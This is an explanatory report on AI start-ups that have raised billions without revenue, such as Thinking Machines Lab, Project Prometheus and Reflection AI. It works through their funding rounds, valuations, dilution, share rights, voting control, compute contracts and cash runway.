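# AI developers with billions in capital and no revenue: assessing their funding, compute, suppliers and expected returns

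## Which companies these are and how much they have raised

A pre-revenue AI developer builds AI models, or methods for building them, and has no product earning material income. The press often calls it a "neolab". Its founders are usually researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta or a leading university. Investors put in hundreds of millions or billions of dollars based on the founders and their research plan.

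The pattern dates from June 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, who had recently been chief scientist of OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), announced Safe Superintelligence. Its only declared product was a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people. The company raised $1 billion within four months, and less than a year later investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had published no roadmap, according to a survey of the field by Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm (one that buys shares in young private companies). By early December 2026, ten of the best-known pre-revenue developers had raised a total of about $37 billion, $5 billion of it unconfirmed. Project Prometheus and Safe Superintelligence raised about 70 per cent of the total.

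### Why the money comes before the customer

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that a training run adjusts as the program processes large amounts of data. Before it has anything to sell, a developer must pay for researchers, for the smaller experiments they devise to find a design worth a full training run, and then for the run itself. *Neolabs*, an account of these companies in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, puts spending on specialists, data and processing capacity at up to hundreds of millions of dollars before a product is ready for sale. An ordinary software start-up can write a cheap first version, find customers and use its sales to raise more money, but a company whose plan depends on an undiscovered training method has no sales to show investors.

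Most of the money goes on compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Radical Ventures puts compute at well over half of a neolab's spending. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, called his company's work "very compute intensive", especially generating data, according to The Decoder's *Jeff Bezos' AI startup Prometheus closes $12 billion round*. Prometheus and Discovery Loop have both raised so much per employee that even very generous pay would leave most of the money for compute. Prometheus has raised about $120 million for each of its roughly 150 employees, and Discovery Loop, which four senior Google researchers founded in August 2026, has raised about $28 million for each of its 43.

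The usual unit for large amounts of compute is the gigawatt, which measures data-centre capacity by the electrical power it draws. One gigawatt is enough to power San Francisco and is about the output of a nuclear power plant, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup*. In August 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, put the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up in The Daily Upside's headline, had raised $2 billion in its only round of known size when it agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's hardware, starting in 2027. Such an agreement, to buy, rent or deploy a stated amount of compute over a stated time, is a compute commitment. The ten companies together have not raised enough to build one gigawatt, so a developer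 that promises one must rent it or find somebody else to pay for the construction.

One recent result challenges the claim that nobody can start for less than hundreds of millions of dollars. Mirendil, a San Francisco company that launched in June 2026, disclosed in October that a single researcher working with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had pretrained a model from scratch in three and a half months on less than $10 million of compute. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) reports that this sum covers the experiments, the final run, the agents' own usage and the data processing. But Mirendil's platform also runs on frontier models (the most capable in the world at a given date) from OpenAI and Anthropic, which other investors had already paid to develop. Pretraining also yields only a base model, which normally needs further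 training before customers can use it. Within a month of the disclosure, Mirendil announced a $1 billion funding round, more than a hundred times the compute bill.

### Rounds, valuations and dilution

A start-up raises money in rounds, each time selling new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price. The early round is called the seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. These names show the order of the rounds but not their size. Discovery Loop's seed round was $1.2 billion. The median venture deal worldwide was $3.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

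The share price in a round implies a value for the whole company. The pre-money valuation is that value just before the new money goes in, and the post-money valuation is the same value plus the new money:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was negotiating a round of $1 billion or more, on terms that valued it at no less than $40 billion "before the investment" (pre-money). By November, it was expected to raise $5 billion at the same pre-money valuation, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), a Russian report that draws on Business Insider. On those terms, the post-money valuation would be $45 billion and the new investors would own 11.1 per cent. If $40 billion were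 instead the post-money valuation, they would own 12.5 per cent and the existing business would be valued at $35 billion.

Press reports often don't say whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money. Project Prometheus raised $12 billion in June 2026, and Verdict's *Jeff Bezos's Prometheus secures $12bn funding at $41bn valuation* puts its value at $41 billion "following the investment". That suggests a post-money figure, so the company would have been worth $29 billion before the investment and the new investors would hold 29 per cent. If $41 billion was the pre-money figure, they hold 23 per cent of a company worth $53 billion.

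A valuation applies the price of the few shares sold in one funding round to all of a company's shares, so it is not a sum anyone has paid for the company. If the company has no sales, there is little to check the valuation against.

Flapping Airplanes, a research company working on ways to train models with less data, raised $180 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion and $1 billion in October at $6 billion, according to *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026). If both valuations are post-money, the January investors bought 12 per cent of the company and the October investors bought a sixth. If the January investors bought nothing in October, their share fell to 10 per cent, an effect called dilution. That stake would be worth $600 million on paper, 3.3 times what they paid, while the company's valuation rose fourfold. Over several large rounds, the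 gap between those multiples widens.

### Three grades of pre-revenue developer

The label covers very different companies. They vary in how much an outsider can inspect or use, and in whether they have any known income.

**Nothing released.** Safe Superintelligence has released no research or products since its founding. In July 2026 Nvidia made what it called a "substantial investment" that would help increase the company's compute tenfold, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture*. The two companies disclosed no terms, but CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* cites a person briefed on the deal for the $5 billion figure, which Bloomberg had reported earlier. Prometheus is the best-funded company in this group. It aims to build an "artificial general engineer" that would design complex physical products, such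 as jet engines and drugs. Bezos has said that it would be premature to give details.

Discovery Loop also belongs in this group for now. Its co-founder Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, announced its $1.2 billion seed round on 2 December. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) writes that the company has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents work on its models and infrastructure, and has begun sharing early results with a small group of companies. He also writes that its staff are ten times as productive as those he has seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he does not name. He gives no valuation or product dates. According to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026), the company plans to be its own first customer.

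**Research or early releases, little known income.** Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. On 16 October 2026 the company released Beam, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its trained parameters (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Outsiders can test Beam, unlike the work of Safe Superintelligence. It trails the best Chinese models on a common test of agent tasks, according to the companies' own published scores. A free download earns nothing by itself, and no revenue figure for Reflection is known. Mirendil also fits this grade because it has published a research result.

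Thinking Machines Lab is a borderline case because it has some revenue. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025. That October it released Tinker, a tool customers use to adapt existing models to narrower tasks, and it has since added a model called Inkling. Its annual revenue run rate, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, passed $100 million by September 2026, according to an unnamed source cited in Rojas's article on Flapping Airplanes. Whether that is "material" depends on the comparison. It would be a respectable income for most companies of that age, but it is a twentieth of the $2 billion seed round and about a five-hundredth of the cost of building the promised gigawatt. If the company confirms the figure and revenue keeps growing, Thinking Machines will be the first of the ten to stop fitting the description.

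**Companies that have left the category.** From 2015 until it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI did research and had little to sell. Its revenue then grew from nothing to more than $10 billion in three years, according to computer scientist Oren Etzioni in GeekWire. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, was in the same position in 2022, before it released Claude. Investors cite these two companies to defend the valuations of newer ones, but the two started with less money. Radical Ventures puts their combined funding up to ChatGPT's launch at $5.3 billion, and Prometheus alone has raised more than three times that in about a year.

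The table lists the companies in order of money raised, as of early December 2026. Figures marked "unconfirmed" come from talks or an unnamed source, and the company has not announced them. The next section examines each disputed round.

| Company | Founded | Money raised | Last confirmed valuation | Main backers | Released | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Prometheus | 2025 | Over $18 billion | $41 billion (June 2026) | Bezos, JPMorgan Chase, BlackRock, DST Global, Goldman Sachs | Nothing | Verdict |
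| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | $3 billion, plus $5 billion from Nvidia (unconfirmed) | $32 billion (2025) | Greenoaks, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet, Nvidia | Nothing | GeekWire, CNA |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | $2.1 billion; talks on $2.5 billion more (unconfirmed) | $8 billion (2025); $25 billion in talks (unconfirmed) | Nvidia, Lightspeed, Sequoia | Beam, an open-weight model | GeekWire, Marshall |
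| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia; $5 billion round not known to have closed (unconfirmed) | $12 billion (2025); $40 billion pre-money (unconfirmed) | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, Accel | Tinker; Inkling model | The Daily Upside, Rojas |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | Not disclosed | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures, Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Alphabet | Nothing public | Dean |
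| Mirendil | 2026 (launch) | $1.2 billion | About $1 billion (June 2026); $5 billion in talks (unconfirmed) | Kleiner Perkins, Clearlake Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Nvidia | One research result | Rojas |
| Flapping Airplanes | Late 2025 | $1.18 billion | $6 billion (October 2026) | Index Ventures, Lux Capital, Sequoia, GV, Nvidia | Nothing | Rojas |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia, Google, UK Sovereign AI | No product | GeekWire |
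| AMI Labs | 2025 | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion (March 2026) | Cathay, Greycroft, Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia, Temasek | No product | GeekWire |
| Recursive Superintelligence | 2025 | $650 million | $4.65 billion | GV, Greycroft, Nvidia, AMD | No product | GeekWire |

The Wall Street Journal first reported the talks behind Reflection's unconfirmed figures, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) repeated them in October. The last three rows come only from Etzioni's table, which predates Prometheus's June round, so they may not include newer rounds. AMI Labs, the company of Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, aims to build models that learn how the physical world behaves. Ineffable Intelligence is betting on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, and Recursive Superintelligence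 on models that improve themselves.

### Why the published totals differ

Etzioni counts twelve companies valued above $1 billion that have no revenue and no product on general sale. Together they have raised about $30 billion, at a combined valuation of about $127 billion. The figures in his table add up to these totals. Prometheus accounts for $16.2 billion, or 55 per cent, of the money raised, and the other eleven for $13.4 billion. The Prometheus figure was provisional, because it matches the company's first $6.2 billion of funding plus a $10 billion round, at a $38 billion valuation, that The Decoder's *Jeff Bezos nears $10 billion funding round for AI lab "Project Prometheus"* described as close to completion. That round closed at $12 billion.

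Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs that have raised more than $40 billion in total. It defines a neolab differently, as a start-up that pursues long-term technical breakthroughs and is typically founded by research scientists or engineers from leading AI organisations, regardless of revenue. Radical attributes only $15 billion of the total to neolabs that pursue general intelligence, which is close to Etzioni's total without Prometheus. The rest presumably went to companies that build models for particular fields, but Radical does not publish a list that would confirm this.

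Radical also has a financial interest in this market. It has invested in World Labs and Ricursive Intelligence, both among Etzioni's twelve, and later co-led Discovery Loop's round. Its survey ends by inviting founders to get in touch. A firm that wants founders and co-investors to see a large and growing movement has a reason to include more companies in it. This doesn't show that the $40 billion figure is false, but the figure should not be used as the amount raised by companies without revenue.

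Narrower counting rules give lower totals. Rojas cites a count of 29 neolabs founded since June 2024 that had raised $23 billion from venture investors. Under 35 per cent of them had a commercial offering. This count includes more than twice as many companies as Etzioni's, but less money. Leaving out Prometheus, whose backers include Bezos and large banks, would produce such a result, though Rojas does not list the companies. The Israeli fund VC Cafe, whose September survey Ámbito reports, reached $11.6 billion for ten companies by adding up only their latest large disclosed rounds.

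Totals also get distorted when people repeat them. Rojas attributes the figure of 40 companies and $40 billion to an unnamed analysis from June 2026 and describes Radical's own count as smaller, but Radical's text contains both numbers.

Etzioni's list, updated for this report, totals about $40 billion for fifteen companies, an eighth of it unconfirmed. The update adds a further $2 billion for Prometheus, a reported $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence, and the money raised by Flapping Airplanes, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. The total matches Radical's figure only by coincidence, because the two cover different companies at different dates.

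### AI's share of world venture capital

Investors put $698.3 billion of venture capital into companies worldwide from January to September 2026, according to CB Insights figures reported by Kommersant, and $495.5 billion of it (71 per cent) went to AI companies. OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together almost a third of all venture capital. AI's share is still 57 per cent if those two companies are excluded from both the AI total and the overall total.

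In the latest full quarter, July to September, AI companies raised $103.3 billion out of a total of $187.2 billion, or 55 per cent, down from an implied 77 per cent in the first half of the year. Much of the fall comes from OpenAI, which raised only $10 billion in the quarter. Funding remained concentrated in large deals, with 299 rounds of $100 million or more, about 4 per cent of all deals, bringing in some 80 per cent of the money. Roughly a third of the quarter's venture capital went to 27 companies with rounds of at least $1 billion, according to the database company Crunchbase, as reported in The National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026). In November the AI drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in a single deal, about 38 per cent of all European technology funding that month, according to Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026).

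All these shares depend on which tracker is used. For venture funding in the third quarter, Crunchbase reports $159 billion, the accounting firm KPMG $170.9 billion (Financial News, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026), and CB Insights $187.2 billion, 18 per cent more than Crunchbase. The gap is wider for AI funding. The data firm Tracxn puts the worldwide total for the nine months at $383.5 billion (ETV Bharat, *India AI Funding Nearly Doubles To Record $1.6 Billion In Jan-Sep 2026*, 2026), which is $112 billion below CB Insights. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) implies a higher figure than Tracxn's for the United States alone, about $427 billion (82.7 per cent of $515.8 billion). Trackers differ in how they define "AI company" and how they treat very large corporate investments. A share is therefore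 meaningful only if both of its figures come from the same tracker. Dividing Tracxn's AI figure by CB Insights' world total, for example, would give 55 per cent for the nine months instead of 71.

Pre-revenue developers are a small part of this boom. The ten companies in the table raised at most about $20 billion in the first nine months of 2026, excluding Nvidia's undisclosed stake in Thinking Machines. That is under 3 per cent of CB Insights' world total and less than a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the same months.

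## Separating the money received from the sum announced

A funding announcement gives one number, but the developer may have received much less than that, or nothing yet. Six checks establish how much it can spend and what investors got in return:

1. Has the round closed, or is it still in talks?
2. Does the valuation include the new money?
3. Do investors pay at once or in stages?
4. Is part of the payment in chips or cloud credit?
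5. What rights do the new shares carry?
6. Who controls the votes?

The order matters because the answers to the other five questions can still change until a round closes. Thinking Machines Lab is a useful test case because in under two years it has had one closed round, one failed attempt, one investment of undisclosed size and one large round whose reported terms have changed several times.

### Has the round closed?

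A funding round usually moves from talks to a term sheet (a short, mostly non-binding outline of the price and main conditions), then to signed contracts, and then to closing, when investors pay and receive their shares. Journalists report on every stage, so a headline figure can refer to any of them.

The clearest evidence that a funding round has closed is a statement from the company. Discovery Loop made one about its seed round on 2 December, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. In the United States, a company may also file a Form D, a notice that many private companies must send to the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of first selling shares. The form lists the amount offered and the amount sold separately. Some companies use an exemption that requires no form, so a missing Form D does not mean that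 no shares were sold.

Thinking Machines' first round passes this check. In June 2025, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the company had raised close to $2 billion, and its spokesperson declined to comment. Murati then confirmed the $2 billion on X, according to Malik's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's AI Startup Raises $2B Seed Funding Round*.

In late 2025, when the company was nine months old, it next sought up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*, but no such round followed. In January 2026 two co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Forkast (2026) counts three such departures and treats them as a sign of internal turmoil, but leaves open whether the lower valuation in later talks reflects that turmoil or a cooler market.

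In March 2026 Nvidia invested in the company and agreed to supply it with chips. Nvidia called the investment "significant" without giving an amount. It counts as money received, but nobody outside the two companies can say how much it was.

The September 2026 talks show how a wrong figure spreads. The Information first reported at least $1 billion, on 3 September, then updated the story to $5 billion to $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half and Accel, an existing investor, in talks to lead. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) found that almost all later coverage had kept the first figure, including an analysis that another outlet published the day after the update. The article's public summary still gives $1 billion, although the headline above it refers to "billions", so anyone who checked the original without a subscription would have confirmed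 the outdated number.

The larger figure came from Andreessen Horowitz, which led the 2025 round and had told its own investors about the talks. A large shareholder probably knows the terms under discussion, but it also benefits when its investors hear that its stake has risen in value. The terms may also change before the parties sign.

The $5 billion round that Business Insider reported in November was due to close that month, but the company and Accel declined to comment, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab*. As of 4 December, there was no public report that it had closed. The company's known receipts are therefore still $2 billion plus Nvidia's undisclosed sum from March. Adding the $5 billion now would more than triple the known figure based on a deal that may still change or fail, as the one in late 2025 did.

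| Date | Sum | Valuation | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion pre-money, $12 billion post-money | Closed | Malik, Bloomberg |
| Late 2025 | Up to $5 billion | At least $50 billion, basis not stated | Failed | The Decoder |
| March 2026 | Undisclosed, from Nvidia | Undisclosed | Invested | NVIDIA |
| September 2026, first report | At least $1 billion | At least $40 billion pre-money | Talks | The Information |
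| September 2026, updated report | $5–6 billion, about half from Nvidia | At least $40 billion pre-money | Talks | Dina |
| November 2026 | $5 billion | $40 billion pre-money | No closing reported by 4 December | *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* |

### Does the valuation include the new money?

The press reported two valuations for Thinking Machines' 2025 round. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gives $10 billion "before the investment", and Reuters gave $12 billion a few weeks later. The first figure is pre-money and the second is post-money, so they differ by the $2 billion invested, which bought a sixth of the company.

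Mixing pre-money and post-money figures distorts comparisons between rounds. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* describes the proposed price as a fourfold increase, which correctly compares one pre-money figure ($40 billion) with another ($10 billion). The post-money figures, $45 billion and $12 billion, give a 3.75-fold increase. The 2025 investors' return would be the new pre-money valuation divided by the old post-money one, $40 billion ÷ $12 billion, or 3.3 times their investment. Their sixth of the company, which cost $2 billion, would be worth $6.7 billion on paper. That estimate is slightly too high, because Nvidia presumably received new shares in March, which would have diluted theirs.

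The size of the drop from the price sought in late 2025 is also uncertain. If the $50 billion was a pre-money figure, the drop is 20 per cent. If it was post-money and included $5 billion of new cash, the pre-money figure was $45 billion and the drop is 11 per cent.

In September it was also unclear whether Nvidia's reported $2.5 billion was part of the $5 billion to $6 billion or came on top of it, as Forkast pointed out. If the total were $6 billion plus a separate $2.5 billion, the new investors would own 17.5 per cent of the company, rather than the 11.1 per cent that $5 billion would buy. The November figure of $5 billion is more consistent with Nvidia's money being included, but it doesn't show Nvidia's share.

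### Do investors pay at once or in stages?

Investors can close a funding round before paying all the money. In a staged round, they agree on the full sum and the price at the start, pay a first instalment (a tranche), and owe the rest only on a set date or when the company meets a condition.

Suppose the $5 billion for Thinking Machines came in two equal tranches, the second dependent on a technical result. The announced figures would still be $5 billion raised and a post-money valuation of $45 billion. If the company did not achieve that result, it would have received $2.5 billion at a post-money valuation of $42.5 billion, and the new investors would own 5.9 per cent instead of 11.1 per cent. It would also have to seek the other $2.5 billion just after a public failure, when other investors are least likely to offer good terms.

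Accounts conflict on how investors pay pre-revenue AI developers. Oren Etzioni, whose GeekWire table the previous section used, writes that investors pay in one large round, whereas biotech investors release money as a company reaches milestones. The Financial Times' Lex column wrote in September 2026 that much of the money in these AI deals is staged or tied to milestones. If Lex is right, many of the totals in the previous section are upper limits on the money received, which matters when estimating how long a company can last.

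There are practical reasons to expect Etzioni's version. A drug trial ends with a result that outsiders can check, so investors can tie a payment to it. A laboratory looking for an unknown training method has few such results, and sought-after founders can refuse conditions when other investors are waiting. But investors gain more from holding back part of the money when the sum is larger, and recent rounds have been far larger than those of 2024.

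Few of these companies' funding terms are documented, and none of the ten in the previous section's table is known to have published a payment schedule. An announcement that a company "has raised" or "has closed" a sum doesn't show that it has received all the money, because investors can close a round that still has tranches to come. Some evidence exists for Thinking Machines' 2025 round, in which the government of Albania, where Murati was born, invested $10 million. It had to amend that year's budget to do so. Charging the whole amount to one year suggests a single payment, which fits Etzioni's account, but the sum was only 0.5 per cent of the round.

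The best-documented staged deal is for OpenAI, which already had revenue. In 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to invest up to $40 billion in the company, with $10 billion due in April and $30 billion in December. The total would have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not completed a corporate restructuring by the end of the year, so half of the announced sum depended on a condition unrelated to research results. The deal shows that AI investors use the kind of terms Lex describes, at least in very large deals, but not that such terms are common among developers without revenue.

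Some of the disagreement may come from the word "staged", which can describe either tranches or separate rounds. Flapping Airplanes' investors also paid in steps, in January and October 2026, but the October payment was a new round at a new price, and nobody had promised it in January. With tranches, the price is fixed at the start and the investor has to pay if the company meets the condition. A company that raises separate rounds carries more risk, but it gets a higher price if its work goes well.

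Etzioni's account is the better starting assumption for first rounds, though the evidence for it is thin. For a round of several billion dollars, particularly if a supplier is investing, it is safer to count only the money that the company or an investor says has been paid.

### Is part of the payment in chips or cloud credit?

A chip maker or cloud company can pay for shares with its own products, and the announced sum may include these at list price. Suppose a developer announces a $1 billion round made up of $600 million in cash and $400 million in cloud credit, which it can't use to pay salaries. If it could rent the same chips elsewhere for 30 per cent less, the credit is worth $280 million to it and the round is worth $880 million.

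Credit can also inflate the valuation. If supplying $400 million of credit costs the cloud company $200 million, it has paid half the stated price for the shares it receives. A valuation that applies the stated price to every share is then based on twice what this investor paid per share.

Cash from a supplier counts as money received, but the developer may already have committed to spending some of it on the supplier's products. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026) calls Nvidia's March investment a "cash infusion" and reports that Thinking Machines will buy billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware under the same partnership. Whether Nvidia would pay its half of the later round in cash is not public. If the round totals $5 billion and Nvidia provides half, the other $2.5 billion would come from investors who aren't also selling the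 company its chips.

### What rights do the new shares carry?

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry protections that founders' and employees' common shares lack. The most basic is the liquidation preference, the right to be repaid first if the company is sold or wound up. The investor can usually either take back the original investment or convert to common shares and receive a percentage of the proceeds.

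A post-money valuation is calculated as if every share carried the newest shares' protections. For example, investors pay $1 billion for 10 per cent of a company, so its post-money valuation is $10 billion. Their shares have a liquidation preference and all the others are common. The company will be sold for either $15 billion or $500 million, with equal probability.

| | Sale for $15 billion | Sale for $500 million | Average |
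|---|---|---|---|
| New investors (10%) | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Everyone else (90%) | $13.5 billion | Nothing | $6.75 billion |
| Whole company | $15 billion | $0.5 billion | $7.75 billion |

The new investors paid a fair price, since their shares are worth $1 billion on average (ignoring the return they would want for waiting and for risk). But the whole company is worth $7.75 billion, so the post-money valuation is 29 per cent too high. The common shares are worth $6.75 billion, not the $9 billion implied by the headline price, so an employee who accepts them at that price overpays by a third.

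In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) estimated the fair value of 135 US unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each share class from legal filings and modelled what each class would receive at different exit values. They then calculated the company value at which the newest shares would be worth what investors paid for them. Reported post-money valuations averaged 48 per cent above this fair value, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100 per cent.

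Many of the protections went well beyond repayment. Gornall and Strebulaev found that 30 per cent of the unicorns had given recent investors seniority over all others. In 24 per cent, recent investors could veto an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on an exchange, if the price was below what they had paid. In 15 per cent, they were guaranteed a minimum return in an IPO. Gornall and Strebulaev also found that common shares were overvalued by 56 per cent and that, after adjusting for investors' terms, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

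In October 2014 investors in the payments company Square paid $15.46 a share, which implied a valuation of $6 billion. Square gave them an IPO guarantee, promising common shares worth at least $18.56 for each share they held if it listed. It listed in November 2015 at $9, so each of their shares converted into about two common shares, at the expense of the other shareholders. Stanford GSB (2017), the business school where Strebulaev teaches, puts the company's value just before the listing at $2.66 billion, less than half the earlier figure.

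The study's results changed little between versions. The school's account covers an earlier sample of 116 companies, of which 53 lost their unicorn status, and the average overvaluation in the 2017 working paper by Gornall and Strebulaev was 50 per cent. A formula that prices weaker shares like stronger ones will almost automatically overstate a company's value, but the size of the error depends on the model's assumptions about how widely company values vary and when investors sell.

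If a $45 billion valuation were 48 per cent above fair value, the fair value would be about $30 billion, or 32 per cent less. This is a rough indication of how much share rights could matter, not an estimate of what Thinking Machines is worth. The study's average may not apply to AI developers, because the companies in it raised their money before the present wave of AI laboratories, and founders whom many investors want to back may grant fewer protections.

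A liquidation preference is also worth little if a failed company has nothing left. If the bad outcome in the example above were zero instead of $500 million, the new investors would need a good outcome of $20 billion to justify the price they paid. The company would then be worth $10 billion on average, the same as its post-money valuation. A pre-revenue developer that spends all its cash on compute before it fails is close to this case. If it stops early, or if a buyer wants its staff and technology, there is something left for the preferred shareholders to claim, and the post-money valuation overstates the company's value by more.

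Each new round can add claims that are paid before the common shares. If all of Thinking Machines' investors have an ordinary preference and the $5 billion round closes, they could claim the first $7 billion of any sale, plus whatever Nvidia paid in March. If the company then sold for $7 billion, employees with common shares would get nothing, even though that price is more than half the company's valuation in its first funding round.

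Outsiders can check some of these terms. Most US start-ups that raise venture capital are incorporated in Delaware, where anyone can order a copy of a company's certificate of incorporation. The certificate normally states the share classes, their liquidation preferences and their voting rights. Payment schedules are usually in the purchase agreement, which is private, and this is one reason the dispute between Etzioni and Lex is hard to settle.

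### Who controls the votes?

Investors don't necessarily get voting power in proportion to the money they put in. According to press reports from 2025, Murati's vote on the Thinking Machines board outweighs all the other directors' votes combined, and the founding shareholders' shares carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares.

With that ratio, founding shareholders who owned 1 per cent of the company would have about half of the votes. If they owned 20 per cent after the proposed round, they would have 96 per cent of the votes. The new investors, who would have paid $5 billion for 11.1 per cent of the shares, would have about 0.5 per cent of the votes if their shares carried one vote each. Dilution can therefore greatly reduce the founders' financial stake before it threatens their control.

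This means the other shareholders probably can't replace Murati, stop a spending plan or force a sale by voting. They may have contractual vetoes over particular decisions, such as issuing more senior shares or selling the company, and those could matter more than their votes. A competition official assessing whether Nvidia can influence the company should look for such vetoes, board seats and conditions in the supply agreement, because the size of Nvidia's shareholding is a poor guide to its influence.

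Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. CNA describes Discovery Loop as one too. Directors of such a company can more easily defend a decision that lowers returns, such as delaying a product, if it serves the stated purpose.

Voting control does not stop staff from leaving. Besides Zoph and Metz, the co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in 2025, and several leading engineers left in the months before the November report. In a company with little revenue, these people are a large part of what investors are paying for. The contracts should show whether founders who leave forfeit any of their shares and whether the shares they keep still carry 100 votes each. If those shares do, people who now work for competitors could still have a say in how the company is run.

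## Converting money into compute and months of work

Two divisions turn a developer's cash into time and processing capacity:

runway in months = cash ÷ monthly spending

chip-hours = compute budget ÷ price per chip-hour

Runway is how long a company can operate on its cash at a given rate of spending, and a chip-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour. Most mistakes in calculating them come from the inputs, because press reports usually give the most a contract could cost and often include money that investors may not have paid yet. Reflection AI, the open-weight developer, is the best case to practise on because it has disclosed its monthly rent.

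### What Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX

On 22 June 2026 Reflection announced that it would rent capacity in Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The owner is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also has an AI division. Reflection will pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, according to the company's own statement in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026). That is six months in 2026 and 36 in the following three years:

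42 months × $150 million = $6.3 billion

Most headlines used this total, but Reflection has promised to pay only a small part of it. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). If Reflection had given notice on 1 October, the earliest date allowed, it would have stopped paying at the end of December, after six months. Its firm commitment is therefore $0.9 billion, or 14 per cent of the total.

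The better estimate of the firm commitment is $900 million, because Quartz (2026) reports that the exit clause can be used only after the three months have passed. Axios's wording also fits a contract that lets a company give notice in July and leave in October, which would halve the commitment to $450 million.

Reflection's firm commitment was $0.9 billion when the rent began. Since October, it has owed about three more months of rent, or $450 million, at any given time. If it gave notice on 4 December, it would pay until early March 2027 and spend about $1.2 billion in all.

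A lower fee in the opening months can also reduce a contract's total. Google, which signed with SpaceX earlier in June, pays a reduced fee until October 2026 and then $920 million a month through June 2029, according to *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026). The 33 months at the full rate come to $30.4 billion, so the reported total of roughly $30 billion leaves out the reduced payments. Reflection's contract also had a ramp period, but Axios places it before 1 July, so the full rate applies to all 42 months and the $6.3 billion total needs no correction.

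SpaceX can also end the agreement with 90 days' notice, and could then give the chips to a better-paying customer or use them itself, although The Tech Portal calls the agreement a guaranteed supply of computing resources. 杨 reports in *SpaceX与Reflection AI签署数十亿美元算力供应协议* that SpaceX's contracts with Google and Anthropic have similar exit terms. Together, the three contracts have a headline value of about $81 billion and a monthly rent of $2.32 billion. If the notice period is 90 days in all three, SpaceX can count on only about $7 billion of future rent once the opening periods are over.

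In July Reflection signed a second compute contract, worth more than $1 billion, with the cloud company Nebius, according to CNA's *AI startup Reflection signs over $1 billion computing deal with Nebius*. The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026) reports that it also runs through 2029. Neither article gives exit terms. If Reflection can't leave early, the Nebius contract commits it to spending more than the SpaceX contract did at the start, although the headline value is about a sixth as large.

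### How long Reflection's money lasts

The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion: $130 million in its first rounds, $2 billion in October 2025 and roughly $2.5 billion in March 2026. If Reflection spent all of it on the SpaceX lease, the money would last 31 months, until January 2029, with 11 months left on the lease.

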